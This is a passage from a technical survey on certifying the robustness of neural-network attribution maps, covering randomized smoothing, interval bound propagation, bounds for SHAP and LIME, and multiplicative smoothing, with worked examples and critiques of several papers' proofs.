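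The proof uses the worst case, which is the score whose average over the noise falls most as the input moves in a given direction. This score is 1 on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the move and 0 on the other. Its average is p when the input lies a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) inside the boundary, and moving the input r closer to the boundary lowers the average to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). No other score with the same starting average can have a lower average after the move, so the bound holds for any network.

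The table gives the bounds for σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25.

| Average before | Lowest possible after | Highest possible after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

A feature with an average of 0.9 stays above one with an average of 0.5, because the first can fall no lower than 0.78 and the second can rise no higher than 0.69. The bound does not certify that the first feature stays above one with an average of 0.7, which could rise to 0.85. It might still do so, since the bound uses the worst case for each feature separately and a single perturbation may be unable to cause both changes.

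Two features i and j can change places only when the lower limit for i meets the upper limit for j. This gives a certified radius for the pair:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) − Φ⁻¹(pⱼ))

The radius is 0.32 for averages of 0.9 and 0.5, and 0.19 for 0.9 and 0.7.

In the max(x₁, x₂) example, the gradient map's entries are already 0 or 1. At (0.50, 0.49) the crease is d = 0.0071 away, so the two averages are Φ(d/σ) and Φ(−d/σ). Substituting them gives R = (σ/2) × (2d/σ) = d. The certified radius equals the true distance to the switch for every σ, because the crease is the flat boundary that the proof treats as the worst case. In a real network the boundaries are curved and fragmented, and the certified radius can be much smaller than the true distance.

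### Why raw gradients need converting

A raw gradient can have any size and either sign, so the bound does not apply to it. Levine and colleagues first tried to fix this with scaled SmoothGrad, which takes the absolute values of each noisy map and divides them by the largest one, but the resulting certificates guaranteed almost nothing on ImageNet.

A likely reason is that a few extreme pixels push the scaled scores of all the others close to zero. If three pixels have gradients of 100, 5 and 3, their scaled scores are 1, 0.05 and 0.03. With r/σ = 0.2, the second score could fall to 0.033 and the third could rise to 0.046, so the bound can't certify their order. The alternative is to give a pixel a score of 1 in each noisy copy where it ranks among the top k, and 0 in the rest. If the second pixel ranks in the top k in 90% of copies and the third in 50%, their average scores are 0.9 and 0.5,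 and the same bound easily certifies their order.

Experiments by Levine and colleagues fit this explanation. When they set the largest 1% of values to 1 and rescaled the other high scores, the certificates were almost as good as with purely binary scores. The drawback of binary scores is that a pixel that barely makes the top k counts as much as the highest-scored one.

### Sparsified SmoothGrad

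Sparsified SmoothGrad computes a gradient map on each noisy copy of the input, sets a chosen top fraction of the map's entries to 1 and the rest to 0, and averages the results. A pixel's final score is the share of copies in which its entry was set to 1.

The certificate must allow for sampling error. With q copies and n scores, every computed average is within

c = √(ln(2n/0.05) / (2q))

of its exact value, with 95% confidence. For the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image and SmoothGrad's usual 50 copies, c is 0.395. Two averages would then have to differ by at least 0.79 before the certificate could order them, even for a tiny perturbation. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies instead, which lowers c to 0.031 and the required gap to 0.062.

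The certificate's lower limit on top-k overlap is the largest i for which the i-th highest score provably stays above the score ranked 2k − i. At least i of the top k features are then guaranteed to remain. Suppose k = 4 and the averages are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05, with σ and r as in the table and no sampling error. The condition holds for i = 2, because the second score can fall only to 0.78 and the sixth can rise only to 0.60. It fails for i = 3, because the third can fall to 0.63 and the fifth can rise to 0.69. The certificate therefore guarantees that at least two of the top four features remain.

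To see why, suppose only one of the original four stayed. The three newcomers would come from rank 5 or below, so at least one would come from rank 7 or below. But the top two provably outrank that newcomer, so both would still be in the top four, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning supports a slightly stronger rule, which compares the i-th score with rank 2k − i + 1 and certifies three of the four here. On images with tens of thousands of top pixels, one rank makes almost no difference.

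Levine and colleagues tested 64 ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 0.03, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and k set to 20% of all values. Sparsified SmoothGrad gave substantial certified overlap. A variant that averages squared gradients without making them binary certified at most 0.023% of the top k, or about 7 of 30,000 values.

They also attacked a differentiable version of the method on CIFAR-10. It resisted the attack significantly better than ordinary SmoothGrad, but no better than averaging squared gradients, whose certificate guaranteed almost nothing on ImageNet. Such a weak certificate therefore doesn't mean that a map is easy to attack. At the larger perturbations, the sparsified method's certificate also guaranteed far less overlap than remained after the attack.

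In the same paper, adversarial training for classification raised top-k overlap on MNIST only from 57.3% to 58.5%, whereas Chen and colleagues had measured a rise of 16 points in their 2019 attribution-training experiments. The two teams used different norms, networks and attribution methods, so the benefit of adversarial training may depend on those choices.

### The Rényi certificate

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) replaced the binary scores with graded ones. On each noisy copy, a pixel's weight depends only on its rank and falls gradually from the top ranks to the bottom. The map is the average of these weights across the copies.

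Their proof borrows from differential privacy, which protects individuals by making a random output almost equally likely with or without their data. It uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, with a parameter α > 1. The argument has three steps:

1. Adding Gaussian noise to an input and to its perturbed copy produces two distributions whose divergence is αr²/(2σ²).
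2. Processing the noisy inputs cannot increase this divergence, so the rankings they produce, and the averaged maps, are at least as close.
3. A formula gives the smallest divergence that would push a chosen number of features out of the top k. If the noise keeps the divergence below that level, the features stay.

For max(x₁, x₂) with σ = 0.1, the two averages are 0.528 and 0.472. As α approaches 1, the smallest divergence that makes them equal is −ln(2√(0.528 × 0.472)), or about 0.0016, which gives a certified radius of 0.0056. The true distance is 0.0071, so the Rényi certificate covers about 80% of it.

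Liu and colleagues also claim certificates in the L∞ norm, using noise from a flatter distribution than the Gaussian. The proof has a gap because it calculates the divergence for one feature that moves by r, but an L∞ attacker can move every feature by r, and the divergences of independent noise values add up. The flatter noise lacks the symmetry that lets Gaussian noise avoid this problem for L2 perturbations. Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so the whole perturbation can be treated as a shift along one axis.

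For an image with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 and α near 1, moving one value by 0.03 produces a divergence of 0.045. Moving all 150,528 values by that amount produces about 6,800, and the flatter noise gives an even larger total.

The table compares the claimed L∞ certificates with the overlap measured on photographs from the VOC2007 collection.

| L∞ attack size | Overlap claimed as certified | Overlap measured under attack |
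|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| 0.03 | 50.8% | 65.6% |
| 0.04 | 27.1% | 62.8% |

The attack targeted the plain gradient map and ignored the smoothing. At 0.02, it still came within 0.2 percentage points of the claimed worst case, so a slightly stronger attack would exceed it. Liu and colleagues did not try an attack designed against the smoothed map.

The graded weights do seem useful when computing power is limited. With 15 noisy copies, overlap under the same attack was 60.8%, compared with 47.7% for Sparsified SmoothGrad. With 30 copies, the figures were 65.7% and 57.0%.

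### Uniform noise and overlapping balls

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, set out to certify the cosine similarity between the original and the perturbed map. As in Uniform Gradient, they average over uniform noise, here drawn from a ball around the input. When the input moves, the ball moves with it. The two averages share every point in the overlap of the two balls, so only the parts outside the overlap can make them differ. If no unsmoothed map is longer than M, the averages differ by at most

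A = M × (volume inside exactly one ball) / (volume of one ball)

From this, Wang and Kong derive a lower limit on the cosine similarity, where ‖h‖ is the length of the smoothed map:

T = ‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + A²)

This limit is not correct in general, and f(x) = |x| is a counterexample. With one feature, a ball of radius 1 is an interval. At x = 0.1, the slope is +1 on 55% of the interval and −1 on 45%, so the average slope is 0.1. At x = −0.1, the average slope is −0.1. The maps at these two points have opposite signs, so their cosine similarity is −1, but the formula guarantees a similarity of at least 0.45 with M = 1 and A = 0.2.

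The formula assumes that any change to the map is perpendicular to the map, but a change that points partly backwards turns the map further. Allowing for every direction gives a limit of √(1 − A²/‖h‖²) when A is smaller than ‖h‖, and no guarantee when A is larger. T is below 0.71 exactly when A exceeds ‖h‖. Every value that Wang and Kong report is below 0.71, so none of them is guaranteed when every direction is allowed. The values range from 0.30 to 0.64 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.30 on ImageNet, at perturbation sizes from 0.5 to 2.0.

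Balls in high dimensions also overlap very little. In the most favourable MNIST setting, with balls of radius 3.5 and a perturbation of 0.5, they share less than 5% of their volume. On ImageNet they share practically none, so A is close to 2M, the largest possible difference between two maps of length M.

Wang and Kong checked their limit against 200,000 attacked MNIST images for each setting, and no attack broke it. The reported values may therefore hold for these networks, but the evidence is experimental and does not certify them.

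Uniform smoothing made maps somewhat more stable on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, raising top-k overlap under attack from 34% to 39% for gradient maps and from 47% to 53% for IG. On a network trained with IG-NORM, overlap fell from 66% to 63% for gradient maps and from 71% to 67% for IG, so adding smoothing to attribution training doesn't necessarily make maps more stable.

### Certifying each pixel

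A certified overlap is one number for the whole image, and it does not tell a reader which bright pixels to trust. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* certifies pixels individually. It treats attribution as segmentation, the task of giving every pixel a label such as "road" or "car". Here the labels are "important" and "unimportant", and the method needs only the output of an attribution method, so it works with any of them:

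1. Sparsify: label the K% of pixels with the highest scores "important" and the rest "unimportant".
2. Vote: repeat this on 100 noisy copies of the image, with σ = 0.15.
3. Abstain: certify a pixel's label only if its probability under noise exceeds a threshold τ = 0.75, and otherwise give no label.
4. Correct for multiple tests, because the program makes this decision for every pixel at once.

All certified pixels share the radius

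R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10

A perturbation of this length cannot lower a probability of 0.75 below Φ(0.674 − 0.674) = 0.5, so the certified label keeps its majority.

The paper states the guarantee more strongly, as an unchanged output for every certified pixel. But a label can keep its majority without passing the threshold again. In the max example with K = 50%, the point (0.58, 0.42) is 0.113 from the crease, and the first feature is "important" with probability 0.77, which is enough for a certificate. A perturbation of 0.10 towards the crease lowers that probability to 0.53. The label still has its majority, but a second run of the procedure would abstain. An attacker inside the radius can therefore make the procedure abstain on a certified "important" pixel, but cannot change its label to "unimportant".

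The correction for multiple tests matters because a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels. The team set the permitted error to 0.001. Applying this limit to each pixel separately could produce up to about 50 false certificates if every pixel's true probability were exactly at the threshold. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest option, divides the permitted error by the number of pixels. This raises the minimum number of matching votes a pixel needs to pass the 0.75 threshold from 89 to 96 out of 100.

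The vote count also explains why no method in the paper certified any pixels at τ = 0.95. If a label's true probability is 0.95, all 100 votes agree by chance 0.6% of the time, which is more than the permitted 0.1%, so even a unanimous vote is not enough to certify a pixel. With the Bonferroni correction, a unanimous vote would be enough only with at least 346 copies.

### Results for twelve attribution methods

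The team compared twelve attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images that two of the networks had classified with high confidence. They computed each map both at the input pixels and at the network's final spatial layer, a coarse grid that they then enlarged to image size. The certified share is the percentage of pixels that receive either label.

The localisation test uses 2 × 2 grids of photographs from different classes. The score is the share of pixels certified as important that fall inside the photograph of the class being explained, so random placement scores 25%. The table summarises the results for ResNet-18.

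| Method | Certified share, input | Localisation, input | Certified share, final layer | Localisation, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE (random masks) | Highest at every radius | Near perfect at K = 10% | High | Good |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Second highest | Near perfect at K = 10% | Below activation methods at larger radii | Good |
| Occlusion (sliding mask) | Low | Near perfect at K = 10% | Much higher than at input | Good |
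| Gradient map | Near zero | Best of all at R = 0.10 | Among the highest | Random |
| Guided backpropagation | Near zero | Worst of the backpropagation methods | Among the highest | Random |
| IG | Near zero | Good | Below activation methods at larger radii | Good |
| Activation methods (Grad-CAM and four relatives) | Low | Worse than random | High | Good, best for CAM and Grad-CAM |

The team tested radii of 0.10, 0.17 and 0.22, adding more noise to reach the larger ones. The certified share fell for most methods as the radius grew. Localisation at the final layer also worsened. Among the activation methods, only CAM and Grad-CAM stayed above random at larger radii. On a vision transformer, RISE remained highly certifiable while the activation methods did poorly.

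Much of this pattern probably comes from how coarse the maps are. RISE builds its masks from a 6 × 6 grid, and final-layer maps have few cells, so neighbouring pixels have similar scores and noise rarely reorders them. The gradient map has a separate score for every pixel, and many of these scores are nearly equal, so noise can reorder them more easily.

An attribution method can have a high certified share and still be useless as an explanation. On ResNet-18, gradient maps and guided backpropagation at the final layer both produced an almost constant grid pattern regardless of the image, which is easy to certify. Similarly, Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate for its prediction guarantees only that it remains so on nearby inputs.

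The certified share also counts "unimportant" pixels. At K = 5%, a method could certify 95% of the image without identifying any important pixels. The localisation score, by contrast, does not depend on how many pixels a method certifies. The gradient map's winning score at the input comes from the few pixels it certified.

To measure faithfulness, the team blanked out pixels certified as important, starting with those still certified at the smallest K, and recorded the network's confidence in the original class. At the input, layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE caused the steepest drops and Grad-CAM the smallest. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE also had the most certified pixels there, so the test may have blanked out more of the image for them. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of pixels for every method.

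At the final layer, removing the first group of pixels changed the prediction for most methods, including gradient maps and guided backpropagation, whose certified pixels were no better placed than random ones. The team suspects that deleting a grid pattern damages the image in a way that changes the prediction, whether or not the deleted pixels mattered.

### What a radius of 0.10 covers

All of these certificates apply to a smoothed map. They do not cover the original heatmap or the network's prediction.

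The radii are also small in practice. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, one of the 255 brightness steps is 0.0039. An L2 radius of 0.03, as in the Sparsified SmoothGrad experiments, covers a one-step change to 58 of an image's 150,528 values. A radius of 0.10 covers 650 such changes, and a radius of 0.22 covers about 3,100. The empirical attacks in earlier sections often moved every value by 8 steps, an L2 distance of 12.2. Covering that distance with a threshold of 0.75 would require noise with σ = 18, which is 18 times the full range of pixel values.

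A stricter threshold enlarges the radius without adding noise, but it requires more samples. Brau and colleagues name this computation and the probabilistic guarantees as the main obstacles to using randomized smoothing in practice. The table shows the smallest number of noisy copies that could certify a pixel at σ = 0.15, assuming every vote agrees and a Bonferroni correction keeps the error for the whole map at 0.001.

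| L2 radius | Required probability | Noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 75% | 62 |
| 0.30 | 97.7% | 771 |
| 0.45 | 99.87% | about 13,000 |
| 0.60 | 99.997% | about 560,000 |

Each noisy copy needs its own attribution map. RISE used 6,000 masks per map in these experiments, so certifying one image with 100 copies took 600,000 evaluations of the network.

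## Certified bounds computed from the network itself

Without using random noise, a program with access to the network's weights can calculate a range that contains every value a gradient entry could take within the perturbation budget. The resulting certificate applies to the network's own gradient map instead of a smoothed one, and it holds with certainty. However, the calculated range can be much wider than the true one.

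### Intervals through both passes

Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, calculate these ranges in four steps:

1. Replace each input value xᵢ with the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε.
2. Carry the intervals forward. For each unit, find the lowest and highest total its inputs could produce, and apply the activation function to both.
3. Find the range of each activation function's derivative. For ReLU, the derivative is 1 if the whole interval is positive, 0 if it is all negative, and anything from 0 to 1 if it crosses zero.
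4. Carry the derivative ranges backward through the weights, until every input feature has an interval for its gradient.

The function max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has one hidden unit. Its gradient with respect to x₁ is the ReLU derivative, and its gradient with respect to x₂ is 1 minus that derivative. The table shows the intervals around (0.50, 0.49).

| Budget ε (L∞) | Range of x₁ − x₂ | ReLU derivative | Gradient for x₁ | Gradient for x₂ |
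|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.002 to 0.018 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.010 | −0.010 to 0.030 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The method certifies the map for every ε below 0.005, the true L∞ distance to the crease. Its intervals bound each entry separately, so at ε = 0.010 they also allow the maps (0, 0) and (1, 1), which never occur because the two entries always sum to 1.

To rule out an attack, the program finds the map within the intervals that lies farthest from the original, or closest to the attacker's target. If that map would not count as a successful attack, no perturbation within the budget can succeed. If it would, the result is inconclusive, because there may be no real input that produces that map. The calculation takes about as long as four forward passes, compared with 600,000 evaluations for the RISE certificate above.

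Wicker and colleagues describe their method as the first formal certification of explanations for general neural networks. *RecurJac* (2018) had already bounded every gradient entry over a region of inputs, but used the bounds to calculate Lipschitz constants.

### Why the ranges widen with depth

Suppose a layer takes two values and returns (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, with biases large enough to keep every ReLU active. Applying two such layers in sequence returns the original values, apart from constants added by the biases. Interval arithmetic does not capture this because it treats the layer's two outputs as independent, and the intervals it computes widen by a factor of √2 at each layer.

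| Layers | True half-width | Calculated half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 10.24 |

Once the intervals are wide enough to cross zero, the ReLU derivatives become uncertain too, and the backward pass multiplies these uncertain derivatives together. In a chain with one unit per layer and every derivative between 0.4 and 0.6, the gradient's upper bound is 1.5 times its lower bound after one layer, 7.6 times after five and 58 times after ten.

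Linear bound propagation reduces this problem by bounding each unit with linear functions of earlier values instead of fixed numbers. The method adds no error through a chain of linear functions, as Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verified SHAP*, so it would give the true width at every depth in the table. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) extends linear bounds to the backward pass.

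Better bounds do not necessarily give useful radii. *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) certifies heatmaps that can be computed with only a forward pass. A class activation map is a weighted sum of the last convolutional layer's outputs, so bounds on those outputs give bounds on every heatmap pixel. The top k pixels are guaranteed to remain the top k if the smallest lower bound among them is at least the largest upper bound among the rest.

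They used a network with four convolutional layers of 8 to 16 filters each, trained on German traffic signs. For one "no entry" sign, they certified the top 15 pixels up to an L∞ radius of 0.0009, which is less than a quarter of one brightness step if pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attack at 0.002 displaced one of them. On average, the certified radii were four to five times smaller than those at which attacks succeeded, so the true robustness radius lies between the two. The certified radii for heatmaps were also almost always smaller than those for predictions.

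### Training with the interval widths

The interval ends come from ordinary arithmetic, so software can differentiate them with respect to the weights. Wicker and colleagues therefore add the total width of the gradient intervals to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + α × Σ (upperᵢ − lowerᵢ)

Adversarial attribution training minimises the worst change that a search finds, which may be smaller than the true worst case. Training with the interval penalty minimises an upper bound on the change any attack can cause. The penalty also counts changes that cannot occur, and it reaches zero only if the gradient is provably constant throughout the neighbourhood. Training with this penalty at extreme settings produced a linear classifier on a two-dimensional dataset.

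The penalty can also cover changes to the weights, which someone might make to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature. Wicker and colleagues let each weight W vary from W − γ|W| to W + γ|W| and carry those intervals through the forward and backward passes. If only the hidden unit's two weights vary in the max example, the unit's total at (0.50, 0.49) stays positive for any γ up to about 1%. The unit's derivative therefore stays at 1, and the gradient for x₁ stays between 0.99 and 1.01. At 2.5% the total could be negative, so the certificate fails.

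Varying the weights means multiplying one interval by another. For a weight between 1.8 and 2.2 and an activation between 0.4 and 0.6, the paper's rule gives 0.68 to 1.32, but the true range is 0.72 to 1.32. This contradicts the paper's claim that the rule is exact unless an interval is centred on zero. The certificates remain valid because the computed range contains the true range.

### Results on six datasets

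The experiments used two financial datasets (Adult and German Credit), handwritten digits, and three sets of 28 × 28 medical images (skin conditions, chest X-rays and blood cells).

| Dataset | Network | Reported loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, German Credit | Two hidden layers of 256 units | None |
| MNIST | Two hidden layers, or a small convolutional network | 2% for every 0.01 of training budget |
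| PneumoniaMNIST | Small convolutional network | 3% |
| DermaMNIST | Small convolutional network | 5% |
| BloodMNIST | Small convolutional network | 20% |

On the financial data, an attack succeeded if it moved gender into the five features with the largest gradients. Only networks trained with the interval penalty had certified explanations. On BloodMNIST, the share of certified images rose from 0% to 73%, but accuracy fell by a fifth. The team thought better tuning could reduce this loss. On PneumoniaMNIST, an ordinary network resisted most attacks but had no useful certificate.

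The main medical tests used an L∞ budget of 0.025, or about six brightness steps at every pixel. For these colour images, which have 2,352 values each, that is an L2 distance of up to 1.2. The noise-based pixel certificates covered a radius of 0.10 on ImageNet, but for much larger images of 150,528 values. The main medical tests also allowed weight changes of 2.5%.

The image certificates are harder to interpret in terms of heatmaps. The attacker's targets had scores of 1 on a 5 × 5 block in a corner and 0 elsewhere, and an attack succeeded if the squared error was at most 0.04. The paper describes this error as a mean over pixels, but then a map of all zeros would be only 25/784 = 0.032 from every target and count as a successful attack. If the error is a sum, the all-zero map is 25 away, and a network can pass just by having tiny gradients. This ambiguity affects the paper's most striking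 result, that no possible input could move the explanation of its fully connected MNIST networks into a corner of the image.

Smaller gradients lower the interval penalty, as Joo and colleagues found for curvature penalties. On PneumoniaMNIST, the average interval width was 10.2 after ordinary training and 0.026 after certified training for predictions, and the interval penalty reduced it roughly another hundredfold. The widths are not relative to gradient length, so part of the drop may be a change of scale. In two other comparisons, a method that simply penalises gradient length gave the second-best certificates. The financial tests avoid the scale problem because they rank features.

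To test whether the maps were informative as well as stable, Wicker and colleagues altered training labels so that models would learn to rely on a sensitive feature. That feature made up a larger share of the total in the gradient maps of networks trained with the interval penalty than in those of networks trained with other methods. This may be because the maps were more faithful or because the nearly linear networks relied on the feature more.

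### A bound that assumes the map is locally linear

Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, use derivatives at the input instead of intervals across the neighbourhood. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the attribution map g with respect to the input. For a gradient map, J is the input Hessian. If ξ is the largest factor by which J lengthens any vector, then for L2 perturbations no longer than ε,

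‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ ξ × ε

The theorem assumes that g is linear throughout the neighbourhood, so J is constant there. For a gradient map, this means the model must be quadratic in that neighbourhood. The result is proven for such models and is an approximation for other networks. Smooth Surface Regularization relies on the same first-order estimate.

Because J is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, Wang and Kong replace ReLU with Softplus. In the max example, the formula's accuracy then depends on β. When the input moves from (0.50, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.50) with β = 10, the formula gives 0.0705 and the map changes by 0.0707, so the bound is slightly too low. With β = 1,000, which follows ReLU more closely, the formula gives 0.0013 but the map changes by 1.41. The formula misses most of this change because it uses derivatives at the starting point, and nearly all the curvature lies at the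 crease.

Wang and Kong tested the bound on ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and on smaller networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, all trained with some form of robust training. Under L2 attacks, up to 6.2% of the IG maps fell outside the bound on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and up to 0.42% on CIFAR-10. These attacks aimed to change the prediction, so attacks aimed at the map might exceed the bound more often. Wang and Kong then multiplied the bound by a correction, which they found by measuring the actual change in the direction where J predicts the largest change. No attack exceeded the corrected bound, but one measurement per image does not prove that the bound holds in other directions.

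For L∞ attacks, finding the worst perturbation exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm is known. A looser formula adds up the absolute values of all entries of JJᵀ, takes the square root and multiplies by ε. No attacked map exceeded this estimate. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.1, the formula put the average angle between maps at no more than 35 to 45 degrees, depending on the training method, while the attacks produced average angles of 22 to 31 degrees. The estimate is therefore informative, but it assumes linearity, so it is not a certificate.

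Requiring the prediction to stay the same does not lower the L2 bound, because Jδ and J(−δ) have the same norm and, under the linear approximation, at least one of δ and −δ keeps the predicted class ahead of the runner-up.

### Bounds for methods that remove features

SHAP applies Shapley values to machine-learning models, and LIME fits a simple linear model to predictions made with some features removed. Both are easier to bound than gradient maps because they use the model's outputs instead of its gradients. A Lipschitz constant L for the model therefore limits how fast SHAP and LIME attributions change, but not how fast gradient maps change.

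Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove that

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ (removal factor) × (summary factor) × ‖δ‖

where φ is the attribution map and distances are L2. With n features, the factors are:

| Choice | Method | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| How to fill in removed features | Fixed baseline values | L |
| | Values drawn from the data, ignoring the remaining features | L |
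| | Values drawn from the data, given the remaining features | L + 2BM |
| How to summarise the outputs | Shapley, Banzhaf or leave-one-out | 2√n |
| | Average output when the feature is present (RISE) | √n |

Here B is the model's largest absolute output, and M is an upper bound on how fast the distribution of the missing features changes with the remaining ones.

When removed features are set to a fixed baseline, perturbing the input by δ changes the output by at most L‖δ‖, whichever features are removed. Each Shapley score is a weighted average of differences between two such outputs, so it changes by at most 2L‖δ‖. The vector of all n scores therefore changes by at most 2√n × L‖δ‖ in Euclidean norm. In the max example, L is 1 and the bound is 0.040, while the Shapley map moves by 0.014.

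LIME has no single factor because its result depends on how the user weights the samples, regularises the linear model and treats its intercept. Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out scores are special cases of LIME, and LIME's default settings are close to ones that make it equivalent to other methods in this family.

Filling in missing features with realistic values can make attributions less stable. For two standardised Gaussian features and a model with L = B = 1, the removal factor is 1 if the features are independent, 4.1 if their correlation is 0.9 and 11 if it is 0.99. When one feature nearly determines the other, a small change in the remaining feature shifts the likely values of the missing one.

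The opposite holds for changes to the model, where realistic filling gives the stronger guarantee. Lin and colleagues prove that the attributions of two models differ by at most the summary factor times the largest difference between their outputs. With ten features and outputs that differ by at most 0.01, Shapley maps differ by at most 0.063. With realistic filling, only output differences on realistic inputs count toward this bound. With the other two options, a manipulated model can have different attributions even if it behaves normally on real data, because its outputs can differ on the artificial inputs that feature removal creates.

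Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often too conservative. For a model that outputs probabilities, a Shapley score lies between −1 and 1 and cannot change by more than 2, so the bound adds nothing unless L‖δ‖ is below 1. For the eight-step ImageNet attack, which has an L2 length of 12.2, L would have to be below 0.08. A smaller Lipschitz constant does help, as the bounds imply. In the team's experiments, stronger weight decay made Shapley attributions more stable on wine-quality data and MNIST. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) studies the same family of methods under a Lipschitz condition that only has to hold with a certain probability.

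### The largest certified networks

The largest network for which Wicker and colleagues report gradient-map certificates has two convolutional layers, one hidden layer of 100 units and just over half a million parameters. They could not certify networks such as VGG-16, which Dombrowski and colleagues attacked in 2019, because the intervals become too wide. Their method also does not cover pooling or batch normalisation layers. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have certified gradient maps on a larger network without sampling. Wang and Kong's ResNet-18 is much larger, but their bound is not a proof.

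Recent progress has been on related problems. Boetius and colleagues compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a network's exact SHAP values. Their algorithm bounds a feature's contribution across many combinations of present and absent features, then splits the combinations into groups until the bounds are close enough. It handles search spaces orders of magnitude larger than earlier exact methods could, although its running time can still grow exponentially with the number of features. The bounds remove the sampling error in SHAP estimates, but they apply to one fixed input, so they do not show how far the values could move under attack.

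Formal verification can also produce explanations directly. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) does this for a network with roughly 230,000 ReLUs, but its guarantee concerns which features can vary without changing the prediction, not the stability of an attribution map.

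## Certifying that selected features preserve the prediction

People often look only at the brightest part of an attribution map and treat it as the evidence for the prediction. A certificate can guarantee that this evidence is sufficient, meaning that revealing more of the input will not change the prediction. Like the verified explanations just described, the certificate covers the prediction, not the stability of the map.

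To test a selection, a program sets the other features to zero and runs the classifier on what remains. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) give an example in which a classifier's probability for "goldfish" was 98.7% on a full photograph of a goldfish and 95.9% on the top quarter of the patches. When they revealed one more patch, the probability fell to 30%, and "axolotl" rose to 55%.

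### Stable predictions and stable maps

Suppose a classifier predicts "yes" when max(x₁, x₂) exceeds 0.4. At (0.50, 0.49), the gradient map selects x₁. That feature alone gives a maximum of 0.50, and revealing x₂ doesn't change it. At (0.49, 0.50), the map selects x₂, which is also sufficient on its own. Both selections pass a test of whether they preserve the prediction, even though a small change in the input switched the selected feature.

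An attribution map that is the same at every input can also fail the test. For example, a classifier might predict "yes" when the score 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 2x₃ is above 0. The score's gradient map is (3, −4, 2) at every input. At (1, 1, 1) the score is 1, so the prediction is "yes". The highest-scored feature, x₁, gives a score of 3 when the other two are set to 0, but revealing x₂ lowers the score to −1 and changes the prediction to "no".

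In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) call a selection of features hard stable with radius r if revealing any set of up to r more features leaves the predicted class unchanged. That class is the model's prediction on the selected features alone, which may differ from its prediction on the full input, so a stable selection can still fail to preserve the original prediction. Xue and colleagues therefore also check for consistency, meaning that the selected features alone give the original prediction. Selecting every feature trivially passes both tests, so a result means little unless the size of the selection is also reported.

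### Multiplicative smoothing

Checking every possible addition is usually infeasible. With 64 patches and 16 selected, there are 2⁴⁸ ways to reveal some of the rest. Multiplicative smoothing (MuS) avoids the search by replacing the classifier with an average over random masks:

1. Choose a probability λ of keeping each feature.
2. Draw a random mask that keeps each feature with probability λ and sets it to zero otherwise.
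3. Run the original classifier on the masked input, and average the class probabilities over many masks.

Revealing one more feature affects a masked copy only if that copy's mask keeps the feature, which happens with probability λ. Revealing r features therefore affects at most a share rλ of the copies. Class probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so no average can change by more than rλ. The top class can fall by that much while the runner-up rises by the same amount, which gives the certified radius

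R = (p_A − p_B) / (2λ)

where p_A and p_B are the averaged probabilities of the top two classes on the selected features.

For example, suppose the top class has probability 0.70 and the runner-up has 0.20, with λ = 1/8. Revealing two features affects at most a quarter of the copies. The top class can fall to 0.45 and the runner-up can rise to 0.45, so the worst case is a tie. The formula gives 0.5/0.25 = 2 added features, and revealing a third could reverse the order.

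The argument does not require the mask to select features independently, so Xue and colleagues construct just 64 masks. They give each feature a fixed offset and use one shared random number to decide which features to keep. At λ = 1/8, each feature appears in exactly 8 of the 64 masks. Averaging over all 64 gives the exact smoothed output, so the certificate holds with certainty. If features were selected independently, an exact average would need 2⁶⁴ evaluations.

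Gaussian noise, the usual choice in randomized smoothing, would not work here because adding it to the mask makes some zeros nonzero. The classifier would then receive part of the features that the explanation is supposed to hide.

### The accuracy cost of masking

The gap between two probabilities is at most 1, so R cannot exceed 1/(2λ). At λ = 1/2, certifying even one feature requires a gap of 1, which means complete certainty. Certifying a larger radius requires a smaller λ, which hides more of the input.

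An explanation also hides the features it doesn't select. If it selects 16 of 64 patches and λ is 1/8, the network receives an average of two patches per copy. The smoothed classifier is unlikely to be confident with so few patches, and low confidence means a small gap and therefore a small radius.

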